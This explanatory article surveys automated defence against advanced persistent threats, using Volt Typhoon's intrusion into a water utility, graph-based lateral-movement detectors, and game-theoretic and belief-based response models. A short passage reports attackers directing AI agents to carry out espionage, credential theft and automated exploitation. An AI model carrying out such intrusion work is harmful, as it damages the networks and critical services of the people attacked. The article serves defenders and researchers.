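# Learning and game-theoretic agents for automated defence against advanced persistent threats

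## What is an advanced persistent threat, and what can an automated defender do about one?

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled and patient intruder, often working for a state, who keeps hidden access to a computer network for a particular purpose, such as stealing documents or being able to switch something off. The intruder usually enters through an exposed device that is less important than the target, then moves from one machine or account to the next inside the network. Security specialists call this lateral movement.

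Most organisations defend themselves with monitoring tools that raise alerts and analysts who decide how to respond. Because there are many alerts and few analysts, researchers have tried to automate some of these decisions. An automated defender receives alerts and chooses responses, such as disconnecting a machine from the network. Its designers draw mainly on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, and game theory, which studies choices whose outcomes depend on what an opponent chooses. Their papers often call the defending software the blue agent and the attacking software the red agent.

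### Nine months in a water utility

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government attributes to China. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a 2024 public advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, describes the group's methods in detail. One victim it describes is a water and wastewater utility.

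The group typically gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall or a VPN gateway, which staff use to connect from outside. At the utility, the intruders obtained an administrator's credentials and connected over the VPN, much as an employee at home would. They used the same credentials to open a session in Remote Desktop Protocol, a standard Windows tool for operating one machine from another. Over nine months they moved to a file server, a domain controller, an Oracle management server and a vCenter server, which manages virtual machines.

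The domain controller was the most valuable of these because it holds the account database for the whole network. Volt Typhoon typically takes a snapshot of the controller's disk, copies the database from it and cracks the hashed passwords offline. The group can then log in with those passwords and has little need for break-in tools.

The vCenter server was next to the systems that run physical equipment. The intruders listed the connections saved on it in PuTTY, a program for controlling machines remotely. Those connections potentially led to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. CISA and its partners concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt such services in a crisis, because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying. The group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

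### From traces to alerts

Each hop on a path like that leaves records. Windows logs the user and source address of every successful remote-desktop session, so a domain controller's login records can show an administrator's account logging in from an unexpected machine. CISA lists the entries that appear in the controller's other logs if somebody then mounts the account database from a disk snapshot, creates a new copy of it in a temporary folder, or clears the security log. Network traffic records show which machine connected to which and when. These records can survive on a central collector even if the intruder wipes the logs on the machine itself, as Volt Typhoon sometimes did.

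Intruders are hard to detect because administrators also open remote sessions and copy databases. Volt Typhoon rarely used malware once inside a network, and in some cases it may have avoided using stolen credentials outside working hours so as not to attract attention.

Signature detection compares records with the patterns of known attacks, such as a particular malicious file or command, so it has little to match when an attacker uses no malicious file. Defenders can instead write rules about the suspicious use of administrators' tools, but Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, points out that they need a great many rules and that some of them fire constantly on legitimate remote administration. Anomaly detection builds a profile of normal use from past records and flags departures from it, which leads to false alarms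 because people often do unusual but innocent things.

A login-graph detector is an anomaly detector for movement between machines. It represents each machine as a point and each login as an arrow from the source machine to the destination. A model uses past logins to estimate the probability of each new arrow, and a low enough probability triggers an alert. An accountant's laptop logging in to the domain controller for the first time, for example, gets a low probability. Some versions also check whether an unlikely arrow shares a machine with other unlikely arrows, because attackers tend to spread from one compromised machine, while harmless anomalies are scattered across the network (Larroche, 2025, *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model*).

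Euler, a login-graph detector from 2023, splits login records into half-hour snapshots and tracks how the pattern of connections changes between them. In *Replication*, Bouček and Husák re-ran it in 2025 on 58 days of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a red team (attackers working with the owner's permission) had been active. Euler flagged 89.6% of the malicious connections and 0.57% of the innocent ones. On a simulated company network from DARPA, the US defence research agency, it flagged only 12.7% of the malicious connections and 0.14% of the innocent ones.

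When attacks are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Larroche counts about 370 million remote logins in the Los Alamos records, of which 702 are labelled malicious. On those logins, Euler's detection rate and its false-alarm rate of 0.57% would produce about 630 true alerts and 2.1 million false ones, or more than 36,000 false alarms a day. This is only an illustration, because Euler's rates come from a filtered version of the records.

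Euler's designers had kept only logins that used NTLM, one of several Windows login protocols. The red team happened to use NTLM, so the filter removed many legitimate logins and no malicious ones. When Larroche put the other logins back, Euler's average precision fell from the reported 5.23% to 0.02%. Average precision is the share of alerts that are real, averaged over all the settings of the alert threshold, so 0.02% means roughly one real alert in 5,000.

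A fairer test for a working security team is how much a detector catches when the team checks only the oddest few connections. Larroche's 2025 detector, which uses a general-purpose graph model with no training on security data, caught 10.4% of the Los Alamos movements when an analyst checked the ten strangest connections in every hour. The figure rises to 17.9% if a movement that the red team repeated counts only once. This takes 240 checks a day, nearly all of them on innocent logins. The checks are still useful because an intrusion usually involves several movements, and an analyst who finds one can follow it to the others. But a person or program that acts on such alerts will mostly be acting on clean machines.

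### What the defender can do, and what a mistake costs

So the price of a response has to include what it does to a machine with nothing wrong with it. The usual choices run from mild to drastic:

| Action | Effect on an intruder | Cost if the machine was clean |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | None yet; the defender gathers more records | Storage and a little attention |
| Investigate | May confirm the intrusion and show its extent | An analyst's time, and some load on the machine |
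| Remove a process | Stops the intruder's running program, though stolen passwords still work | A user loses unsaved work, or a service stops |
| Disable an account | Makes the stolen login useless | An employee cannot work; automatic jobs under that account fail |
| Isolate the machine | Blocks movement to and from it | Everyone who relies on the machine loses it until somebody reconnects it |
| Restore from a clean copy | Removes whatever the intruder installed there | Downtime, and the loss of any work since the last copy |
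| Place a decoy | Draws the intruder to a fake machine or password that no employee has reason to touch | Setup and upkeep; the real machine runs on undisturbed |

The disruption caused by isolating a machine depends on what the machine does. Isolating a laptop interrupts one person's work for an afternoon, while isolating a domain controller can stop a whole company from logging in.

Waiting can also do serious harm if the machine was compromised, as Volt Typhoon's victims show. CISA tells any organisation that finds or suspects the group on its network to assume that the intruders have the whole account database. The organisation should disconnect its network from the internet and reset every user's password, including that of one special account, which it must reset twice because the system remembers the previous password. CISA warns that the organisation must know what depends on the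 connection before cutting it, because disconnecting could interrupt the same critical service that the intruder was only preparing to interrupt. If the defender doesn't want to alert the intruder, it can instead reduce the privileges of the affected accounts and leave them working.

### Playbooks and the demand for speed

Many security teams already automate their responses with playbooks, which are fixed sequences of actions that people write in advance. For example, if a tool reports password theft on a workstation, a playbook might isolate the workstation, disable the account and open a ticket. Playbooks are easy to read and audit, but they respond the same way every time, so an intruder who works out the trigger can avoid setting it off. The people who write them must also decide beforehand how much disruption to accept to reduce risk, often with a single threshold for very different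 situations.

A learned or computed policy replaces the hand-written sequence. The designer specifies what the defender can observe, what it can do and how bad each outcome is, and an algorithm works out which action to take after which observations. The designer still has to make the value judgements, but does so by scoring outcomes instead of writing instructions. Such policies have so far stayed almost entirely in research.

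The usual argument for automating defence is speed. Breakout time is the interval between an intruder's first access and the first lateral movement. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* reports that the security company put the 2025 average at 29 minutes for financially motivated attackers, 65% faster than the year before. ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber-Threat Report* (2026) found an average of 34 minutes, down from 48. The fastest intruders in that report moved laterally within 4 minutes and took data out within 6. Larroche's detector can score logins only at the end of each hour, so a lateral movement at five past the hour goes unreported for 55 minutes. Waiting for a person's approval adds further delay.

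CrowdStrike's average breakout time is for criminals, though, and Volt Typhoon spent nine months moving through four servers. The hard part with an intruder that slow is noticing it, and an analyst who takes a day to respond may lose very little. A stronger reason than breakout times for machine-speed response to APTs is therefore that intruders have begun to hand the work to AI agents.

Attackers already use AI for espionage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that an attacker had used its coding tool to do 80–90% of a campaign's tactical work, including lateral movement, and that the tool sent requests faster than any human team could. A year later, Google's analysts described what they believe is the first attack that AI ran from end to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the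 first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system compares widely used software before and after a security fix, infers the flaw it repairs, then writes and launches an attack on that flaw. In another case, which Google published in September 2026, a suspected criminal's agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and handled technical problems without an operator. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*.

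Four of Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Google's analysts found that the automated tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found distinctive traces in campaigns whose agents used standard tools. For now, an intrusion run by agents may therefore be easier to detect than one by Volt Typhoon, but much harder to respond to by hand.

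### The basic vocabulary, on three machines

Research on automated defenders uses a few terms from reinforcement learning and game theory. An example network with an office laptop, a file server and a workstation that controls pumps is enough to explain them.

The *state* is the full situation at one moment, here the list of machines the intruder holds. Each of the three machines is either held or clean, so there are eight possible states. An *action* is something the defender can do in one time step, such as waiting or restoring the server. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Suppose the defender loses 2 points for restoring a machine and 10 for every step the intruder is on the pump workstation. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, and the defender aims to make it as high as possible, which in this example means as close to zero as possible. A *policy* is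 the rule that picks the actions. A crude example is to restore the server whenever there is an alert about it and otherwise wait.

The network is a *Markov decision process* if the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the defender's action. For example, an intruder on a laptop might have a 30% chance of reaching the server in the next step if the defender waits, no matter how the intruder got onto the laptop. This model assumes that the defender can see the state, but real defenders see alerts, some of them false, and have to guess the state from them. A model with a hidden state is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The defender's guess is called its *belief*. It might be a 20% probability that the intruder holds the server, which the defender revises as alerts come in.

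With a network this small, a computer can calculate the best policy directly. For larger networks, researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many simulated runs and shifts its policy towards the choices that brought higher returns.

All of this assumes that the intruder acts according to fixed probabilities, whereas game theory models the intruder as making choices, as the defender does. In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one side gains the other loses. Network defence is only roughly zero-sum, because a needless restoration hurts the defender without helping the intruder, but the assumption makes games much easier to solve.

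Suppose the intruder holds the laptop and tries for one of the other machines each night. The server is worth 1 point and the pump workstation 3, and the defender can guard only one of them. A defender who always guards the workstation loses the server every night. The defender does better with a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. If the defender guards the workstation on three nights out of four, the intruder can expect 0.75 points a night from either target, so neither is a better choice. The intruder's best mix is to try for the server on three nights out of four, because the server is worth less but is usually unguarded. This pair of strategies is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Whatever the intruder does, the defender's mix keeps the average loss at or below 0.75 points a night, provided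 that the values are right and the intruder has no third option.

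## Where should a defender look when the attacker can choose any route?

An intruder inside a company network can take one of two routes. One leads to a database server worth 10 points to the company, the other to a mail server worth 4. The defender has time to inspect one route and catches the intruder if it is the one the intruder takes. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

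Against an intruder who knows the defender's habit, always inspecting the database route loses 4 points every time and always inspecting the mail route loses 10. As with the file server and the pump workstation earlier, a mixed strategy does better. Suppose that the defender inspects the database route with probability p and the mail route otherwise. An intruder heading for the database gets through with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is 10(1 − p). An intruder heading for the mail server gets through whenever the defender is looking at the database route, so the expected loss is 4p. Raising p protects the database and exposes the mail server, and the worse of the two losses is smallest where they are equal:

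10(1 − p) = 4p, which gives p = 10/14 = 5/7.

The expected loss is then 4 × 5/7 = 20/7, or about 2.9 points, whichever server the intruder attacks. The intruder does best by attacking the database with probability 2/7.

The defender's mix is a min-max strategy: no other mix has a smaller expected loss against the intruder's best reply. In a zero-sum game, it is also the defender's equilibrium strategy. The limit of 20/7 holds whatever the intruder wants, under the same conditions as in the earlier game, but only if the intruder cannot find out which route the defender is inspecting that day.

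Inspections also miss intruders. If an inspection of the right route catches the intruder only 80% of the time, the same calculation gives p = 23/28, or about 82%, so the defender should watch the database route even more often. The expected loss is then 24/7, or about 3.4 points.

### From two routes to an attack graph

Larger networks need a map, such as an attack graph, in which each node is a machine the intruder could hold or a flaw it could exploit, and each edge is a step from one node to the next. The attacker chooses a path from an entry point to a valuable target, and the defender chooses a set of nodes to watch with sensors. Analysts can assign a loss to each pairing of path and sensor set, then compute the min-max mix by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

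The hard part is putting a number on each loss. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2022) replaces each number with a probability distribution, which can come from simulations or from experts who disagree. The distributions can also account for differences in timing. Staff may be able to act only at certain hours, while the intruder can move at any time, so the same defence against the same attack can have different results depending on how far the intruder has got.

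The defender then needs a way to rank distributions, and Rass and colleagues prefer the one that makes the worst loss least likely. When both sides play their equilibrium mixes in the two-server game, the defender loses nothing 41% of the time, 4 points 51% of the time and 10 points 8% of the time. A company that could survive losing 4 points but not 10 might reasonably consider that 8% chance unacceptable. Under this ranking, it would instead always inspect the database route and accept a higher average loss.

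Games whose outcomes are probability distributions are harder to solve than ordinary ones. A common method is fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly picks its best reply to the other's past choices. In these games, it can settle on a point that isn't an equilibrium.

### An intruder who moves while the defender is away

Rass also worked on an earlier game, Cut-The-Rope, in which the intruder moves along one path and leaves a backdoor at each node. If a spot check finds a backdoor, the intruder falls back to the node before it. The intruder has to choose the whole path at the start, which is unrealistic for someone who scouts the network while moving through it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) lets the intruder choose again at every node.

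In the model, the defender returns at random times, and the intruder can take several steps between visits, averaging two in the case studies. The next event is therefore always a step by the intruder with probability 2/3 or a visit by the defender with probability 1/3. The intruder's chance of completing n steps before the next visit is (2/3)ⁿ, which is 44% for two steps and 13% for five. If the defender visited twice as often, those chances would fall to 25% and 3%.

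In Kouam and Rass's model, the defender doesn't know where the intruder is and assumes that every node except the targets is equally likely. It places sensors on a fixed number of nodes, and an intruder who steps on one is always caught. Kouam and Rass work out the best placement against an intruder who sees exactly where the sensors are, one who knows nothing about them, and one who holds uncertain beliefs about them. In the last case, the defender can plant misleading clues. They prove that planning for the misled intruder is never worse on average than planning for the one who sees the sensors, provided that the defender knows what beliefs the clues produce, though a defender would rarely know this about a real intruder.

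The method was tested on attack graphs of two robots and a deliberately vulnerable web application. The graph of the MiR100, a robot that carries goods around factories, has 16 nodes and 24 edges. Many of its routes run through a single node, so the best placement of defences was the same whatever the intruder knew. With five protected nodes, the intruder's chance of success was 2.5%, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded the shortest paths.

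The web application, Unguard, has 33 nodes, 57 edges and no single bottleneck. Its best placement did depend on what the intruder knew. A database was useful to protect because it lay on two otherwise separate attack paths. With five protected nodes, the intruder succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 27.5% under the shortest-path rule. Blocking the shortest path helped little because the intruder could take a parallel path.

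These results are calculated on graphs and assume perfect sensors, and the shortest-path rule is a weak baseline. A sensible engineer would guard the bottlenecks on the MiR100 graph, and Kouam and Rass conclude that this is enough on such a network.

They also restrict the defender to fixed placements, arguing that security teams find random ones hard to carry out. A small example from their paper suggests this can weaken the defence. The intruder has two short routes that each succeed 80% of the time if unguarded, and a long one that succeeds 35% of the time. If the defender puts its one sensor on a short route and the intruder knows it, the intruder takes the other and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender instead tossed a coin each night to decide which short route to guard, and the intruder couldn't see that night's placement, no route would succeed more than 40% of the time.

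### FlipIt: retaking a machine without knowing who holds it

A defender facing a patient intruder often can't tell whether a machine is already compromised. FlipIt, a game published in 2013 by Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest, models this problem. Two players compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can seize it at any moment by making a move, but neither sees the other's moves as they happen. For example, the defender might reset a password and the attacker might steal the new one. Players gain points for the time they hold the resource and lose points for each move. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) describes FlipIt as the start of one of the two main approaches to modelling APTs as games. The other follows an attack through its stages.

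Suppose the defender resets a server every 10 days, the attacker breaks in every 20 days, and neither times its moves by the other's. Each break-in happens at a random point between two resets, so the attacker controls the server for an average of 5 days in every 20, or a quarter of the time.

Whether the defender should reset more often depends on how much a reset costs. Suppose one reset costs the company as much as 2.5 days with an attacker on the server. Resetting every 10 days then costs the equivalent of 0.25 days of attacker control per day, and the attacker's actual control adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Resetting every 5 days halves the lost control to 0.125 but doubles the cost of resets to 0.5, so the total rises to 0.625. Resetting every 20 days also comes to 0.625. Ten days is the best interval against this attacker, though a cheaper reset would justify a shorter one.

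A regular reset schedule is dangerous if the attacker discovers it. The same attacker could then break in just after a reset and hold the server for almost 10 days in every 20, twice as long as before. An attacker who broke in just after every reset would hold it nearly all the time.

The defender can guard against this by resetting at random intervals, as Kouam and Rass do, so that the time since the last reset does not help the attacker predict the next one. If the gaps still average 10 days, an attacker who breaks in every 20 days has control 43% of the time, however much it knows about past resets. An attacker who breaks in every 10 days has control 63% of the time. Random timing protects the defender better than a regular schedule that leaks, but worse than one that stays secret, which would hold the 20-day attacker to 25%.

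### Following suspicious data inside a computer

Inside a single computer, the intruder's routes are the paths that data take between programs and files. Dynamic information flow tracking follows these paths by tagging any data from a suspicious source, such as an unfamiliar internet address. If a program reads tagged data, the tracker also tags what the program writes. At chosen points, which researchers call traps, the defender analyses a tagged flow to decide whether it is malicious.

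Much harmless data also comes from the internet and gets tagged, and analysing all of it would slow the machine badly. The defender therefore has to choose where analysis is worth the slowdown. Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats*, modelled this choice as a game on a graph of the computer's programs, files and connections.

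Several tagged flows move through the graph at once, and one of them is the attack. The defender can see where each flow is but doesn't know which one is malicious. On its turn, the defender analyses at most one flow. The attacker then moves the malicious flow to a neighbouring node or gives up, while the benign flows move as usual. The analysis has known false-negative and false-positive rates.

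The defender gains points for catching the attack and loses points if the attack reaches its target. It also loses points for each analysis it runs. The attacker gains points for reaching the target and loses them if caught. If the defender flags an innocent flow as malicious, the game also ends and the attacker wins, because the real attack is still running. The game isn't zero-sum, since the attacker doesn't gain the points the defender loses by running analyses.

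Moothedath and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the defender sets its traps on a minimum cut, while the attacker picks a path that crosses the cut only once. A cut is a set of nodes that every path from entry to target must cross, and the minimum cut is the one with the lowest total weight. The defender analyses flows at each cut node with equal probability. If the cut has two nodes and three tagged flows are moving through the network, that probability is one half, because two flows may reach the cut at the same moment and the defender can analyse only one.

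The test used logs from a DARPA exercise in which a red team used stolen credentials to copy sensitive files. The full graph had 299 nodes and 6,398 edges, with 13 possible attack paths. The minimum cut had two nodes, one of which was sudo, a program that lets a user act as administrator. Over 1,000 simulated runs for each setting, traps on the minimum cut gave the defender a better average payoff than traps on a non-minimum cut or on nodes that did not form a cut. The simulated attacker picked one of the 13 paths at random and did not react to the defender.

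The game compared less favourably with hand-written rules. On the path the red team took, the rules called for analysis at three nodes and the game only at sudo. With a 20% miss rate, one analysis catches the attack 80% of the time, while three would catch it about 99% of the time if their misses were independent. But the three nodes carried 19% of all the information flows on the machine, compared with 0.6% for sudo alone. Moothedath and colleagues found that the rules did better than the game when analysis added little overhead, but worse when it added a lot.

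This result seems slightly at odds with the theorem. The red team's path crosses the cut once, so the attacker could choose it in equilibrium, and the defender should have no better reply than the minimum cut. The experiment isn't a strict counterexample, because it set the false-alarm rate to zero and the proof assumes a positive rate. Still, it suggests using the minimum cut to reduce analysis and adding more traps where missing an attack would be disastrous.

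### Learning when the error rates are unknown

A defender rarely knows how often its analysis will miss an attack designed to evade it. Sahabandu, Moothedath and colleagues let a program learn the equilibrium by playing the game in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games* (2020). In their game, the attack has several stages, both sides choose at the same time, and an attacker who is caught or gives up starts over. Each side tries to maximise its long-run average reward.

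After every step, the program compares the reward it received with its prediction. It uses the difference to correct its estimates of how good each position is for each side and of both sides' average rewards. It then shifts both sides' policies a little towards equilibrium. The position estimates change fastest and the policies slowest, so the policies hardly move while the program evaluates them. Sahabandu and colleagues prove that this process converges to an equilibrium.

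The training has to happen in advance, because each side's update uses the other side's errors, which a real attacker would not share. The program is never given the error rates, but its training still has to include misses at a realistic rate. In a simulation, the designer has to guess that rate.

The experiment used logs from a ransomware attack on a Linux computer. After pruning, the graph had 18 nodes and 29 edges. Over 2.5 million steps, the measure of distance from equilibrium fell close to zero. The learned defender also earned more than one that chose at random and one that always checked just before the attacker's target. However, Sahabandu and colleagues kept the attacker's policy fixed at its equilibrium for all three defenders. An equilibrium defender is by definition the best reply to that attacker, so the comparison confirms that the learning worked but gives little idea of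 how the defender would do against other attackers.

The min-max guarantee holds again in the version of the game in *Stochastic Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Game using Supervised Learning* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2020). The defender gets a fixed prize if it catches the attacker or the attacker gives up, and nothing if the attack succeeds or the defender condemns an innocent flow. Each node then becomes a small inspection game, much like the one with the two servers, in which the attacker picks the next node and the defender picks one to check. A computer can solve the small games at the targets first, then use their values to solve the ones before them.

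If the graph has loops, the computer repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. This took 32 rounds on a recorded attack through the Firefox browser, whose graph had 30 nodes and 74 edges after pruning. When the error rates were unknown, the team trained a neural network on 100,000 simulated games to predict the values, then used the predictions to solve the small games. The result is only an approximate equilibrium, and the predictions got worse as the prize got larger.

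In all three tracking studies, the researchers knew where the recorded attack had entered and what it targeted, and they cut the graph down to the paths between those points. A working defender would know neither before an attack and would have to cover many possible entry points and targets.

### Guessed payoffs, careless attackers and large networks

Collins and colleagues examined 80 papers on game theory in cybersecurity and asked why, as far as they knew, security teams hardly use any of this work. They say the models give at least partial guidance on the decisions they address. Their main criticism is that most of the models leave out the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's identity, goals and capabilities, which are normally all needed to compute an equilibrium.

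Wrong payoffs can increase the defender's losses. Suppose the mail server in the opening example is worth 8 points, not 4. A defender who still inspects the database route five times in seven can lose 40/7, or 5.7 points on average, to an intruder who goes for the mail server. With the right value, the defender would inspect the database route five times in nine and limit the average loss to 4.4 points. The tracking studies have the same weakness. In one, the defender gains 1,000 points for catching the attack and loses 1,000 for missing it, but nobody measured either number.

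One reply is that a min-max defender needs to know only its own losses, not the attacker's motives. A company can estimate what an outage would cost it far more easily than what a foreign intelligence service would pay for its files. The distributions of Rass and colleagues also help, because experts who disagree don't have to settle on one number, though somebody still has to supply the estimates. Collins and colleagues recommend building models on existing standards such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws. That would at least give the inputs a known source. But a severe flaw on an unimportant machine may cost a company very little, so the scores can't replace the company's own estimate of its losses.

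Another objection is that real attackers follow habits, favour certain tools and make mistakes instead of calculating equilibria. In a zero-sum game, this can't raise the defender's expected loss above the min-max limit, but it can make the min-max strategy worse than one tailored to the attacker. If a particular intruder always goes for the mail server, a defender using the 5/7 mix loses 20/7 on average, while one who knew the habit could guard the mail route and lose nothing. The defender using the mix accepts that extra loss in exchange for protection against an intruder who changes habits.

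The guarantee is weaker when the game isn't zero-sum. Moothedath and colleagues point out that an attacker who deviates from the equilibrium cannot improve its own payoff, which is true by definition. But an attacker who deviates by mistake might still do the defender more harm than one who follows the equilibrium.

I think the more serious problem is a missing route.

The min-max limit applies only to the routes on the list. If an attacker found a previously unknown flaw that led straight to the database, the defender would lose the full 10 points, however carefully it mixed its inspections. The list can also depend on which agent draws it up. Kouam and Rass mapped Unguard with an AI hacking tool and note that different agents within that tool produce different attack graphs.

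Network size is a further obstacle. Choosing 5 of Unguard's 28 non-target nodes to protect gives 98,280 possible placements, which a computer can check one by one. Choosing 20 machines out of 1,000 gives more than 10⁴¹. In the tracking game, the number of states grows as the number of nodes to the power of the number of tagged flows, so 299 nodes and three flows give nearly 27 million states.

Minimum-cut algorithms stay fast on large graphs, and so does working backwards from the targets when the graph has no loops and the game involves only one flow at a time. Methods such as self-play and double oracle build up a small set of good strategies instead of listing every one.

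Networks also change, and Collins and colleagues criticise models that give an answer for one fixed set of numbers with no procedure for updating it. They recommend that designers use the information a defender really has, including unreliable alerts. In Kouam and Rass's model, the defender gets no alerts before it places its sensors, so it never revises its belief about where the intruder is.

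## When should a defender act on an uncertain alarm?

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder controls a particular server, which a monitoring tool checks regularly. Each check raises an alert 50% of the time if the intruder is there and 5% of the time if the server is clean, so an alert is ten times as likely if the intruder is there.

The simplest way to update the belief is to work in odds. The odds of an intrusion start at 1 to 99, and each alert multiplies them by ten if the alerts are independent:

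| Alerts in a row | Odds of an intrusion | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

A quiet check is also evidence. It multiplies the odds by 50/95, so one quiet check after the first alert lowers the belief from 9% back to 5%.

Suppose that isolating the server loses the defender 5 points and ignoring an intruder loses 50. If the defender believes an intruder is present with probability b, ignoring the alerts loses 50b points on average, so isolation loses less when b is above 10%. After one alert, the expected loss from doing nothing is 4.6 points, so the defender should wait. After two, it is 25 points, so the defender should isolate the server.

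This rule assumes that the defender must either isolate now or never isolate, but a defender who waits sees the result of the next check. Suppose the belief is 15% and letting an intruder stay for one more check does only 2 points of harm. Isolating now does 5 points of harm. Waiting for one more check, then isolating only if it raises an alert, does 4.6 points on average. The defender should therefore wait, even though the belief is above the 10% threshold. The best policy has to account for what the defender may learn later, and a POMDP includes this in the calculation.

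### Updating a belief as the network changes

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, define a POMDP as a list of nine items, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ, ρ₁, T, O, Z⟩. For the server, they could be:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | States | Clean, compromised |
| A | Actions | Wait, isolate |
| P | Probability of each next state | A clean server has a 1% chance of being compromised at each step |
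| R | Rewards | −5 for isolating, −50 for ignoring an intruder |
| γ | Discount factor: the weight of a reward one step later | 1 if later losses count in full |
| ρ₁ | Starting probabilities | 99% clean, 1% compromised |
| T | Length of a run | Until the defender isolates the server |
| O | Possible observations | Alert, no alert |
| Z | Probability of each observation in each state | Alerts on 50% or 5% of checks |

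After taking action a and observing o, the defender computes a new belief b′ from the old belief b:

b′(s′) = C · Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state s′ before the defender looks at the new observation. Z weights each probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and C scales the results so they add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the decision, so the defender can discard the old alerts.

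In the example, the belief after the first alert is 9.2%. Because a new intrusion could begin before the next check, the prediction rises to 10.1%. A second alert then raises the belief to 53%, slightly more than the 50% in the first table.

### Why the best policy is often a threshold

Deciding when to act on an uncertain alarm is an optimal stopping problem, in which someone watches a process and has to choose when to act. Deciding when to accept an offer for a house is another example.

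If the defender has only one action and the run ends when it acts, the best policy is to act whenever its estimated probability of an intrusion reaches a threshold. The expected return from acting now is a straight line when plotted against this probability. The expected return from waiting is a curve that sags in the middle, because a defender who is unsure which of two situations it faces can do no better on average than one who knows. A straight line can lie above such a curve only over one unbroken range. Acting is best when an intrusion is certain, so this range runs from the threshold up to 100%.

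Hammar and Stadler extend the result to a defender who takes several actions in a fixed order. Each action has its own threshold, which is at least as high as the one before it. The defender might revoke passwords at a fairly low belief and block the whole network connection only at a high one.

When the defender has several actions, the proof requires that a larger number of alerts be stronger evidence of an intrusion. An intruder who switches off the monitoring tool could break this condition, because seeing no alerts would then be more suspicious than seeing a few.

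### Learning the thresholds

Computing an exact threshold is practical only for very small problems. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) gives a threshold belief of 35.7% for a problem with only a few possible observations.

For larger problems, Hammar and Stadler use trial and error. Their program starts with random thresholds and moves each one slightly up or down at random. It simulates one run with these changes and another with the changes reversed, then shifts the thresholds towards the better result. This can get stuck at a set of thresholds that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so they repeat the training from different starting points.

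They tested the method with simulated users on a small cyber range of 31 components, including web servers, databases and a gateway. The defender could revoke all user certificates, then block addresses that the intrusion detector had flagged, then block all incoming traffic at the gateway, which also shut out the users. Stopping the three scripted attackers, called novice, experienced and expert, took one, two and three of these actions respectively.

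Hammar and Stadler recorded alerts and login attempts over 21,000 steps of 30 seconds each. They built a simulator from these records and trained a separate policy against each attacker for 10,000 runs. The policies stopped nearly every intrusion and rarely used up their actions before one began. They did much better than Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, when it was set to block traffic by its own rules. Results on the cyber range were close to those in the simulator, although each evaluation on the range used only five runs. PPO, a general-purpose reinforcement learning method, reached similar results but took longer because it searched a much larger set of policies.

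The policies were more likely to act too early against the experienced and expert attackers, whose alert counts mostly overlapped with those of ordinary traffic. Each policy also faced the attacker it had trained against, whereas a real defender would not know which kind of attacker to expect.

Intrusions were also unrealistically common. With a 1% chance of an intrusion starting in each 30-second step, one began after 50 minutes on average. If a company expected one intrusion a year, the chance per step would be about one in a million. Starting from that chance, five of the alerts in the opening example would raise the probability of an intrusion to only about 9%, and the defender would need a sixth alert before isolating the server.

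### Correlated alerts and wrong alert rates

The belief update multiplies the odds by ten for each alert only if the alerts are independent once the state is known. Suppose a nightly backup sets off the tool at two checks in a row. The second alert adds almost no information, so the belief should stay near 9%. A defender who treats the two alerts as independent would raise the belief to 50% and isolate a clean server. Designers can prevent this by adding "backup running" to the hidden state, but each yes-or-no cause they add doubles the number of states.

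Wrong alert rates can do as much damage. If a clean server causes alerts on 20% of checks instead of the assumed 5%, the estimated probability of an intrusion after two alerts should be 6%, not 50%. Overestimating the intruder's alert rate helps a careful intruder. If the intruder causes alerts on only 5% of checks, as a clean server does, the alerts carry no information, but a defender using the old rates would still nearly halve the odds of an intrusion after every check without an alert.

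A company can estimate its false-alarm rate from ordinary traffic. Estimating how often it misses intrusions is harder, because it usually has few confirmed intrusions to work from and the next intruder may behave differently. Hammar and Stadler could measure both rates because they ran the attacks themselves.

### An attacker who knows what the defender sees

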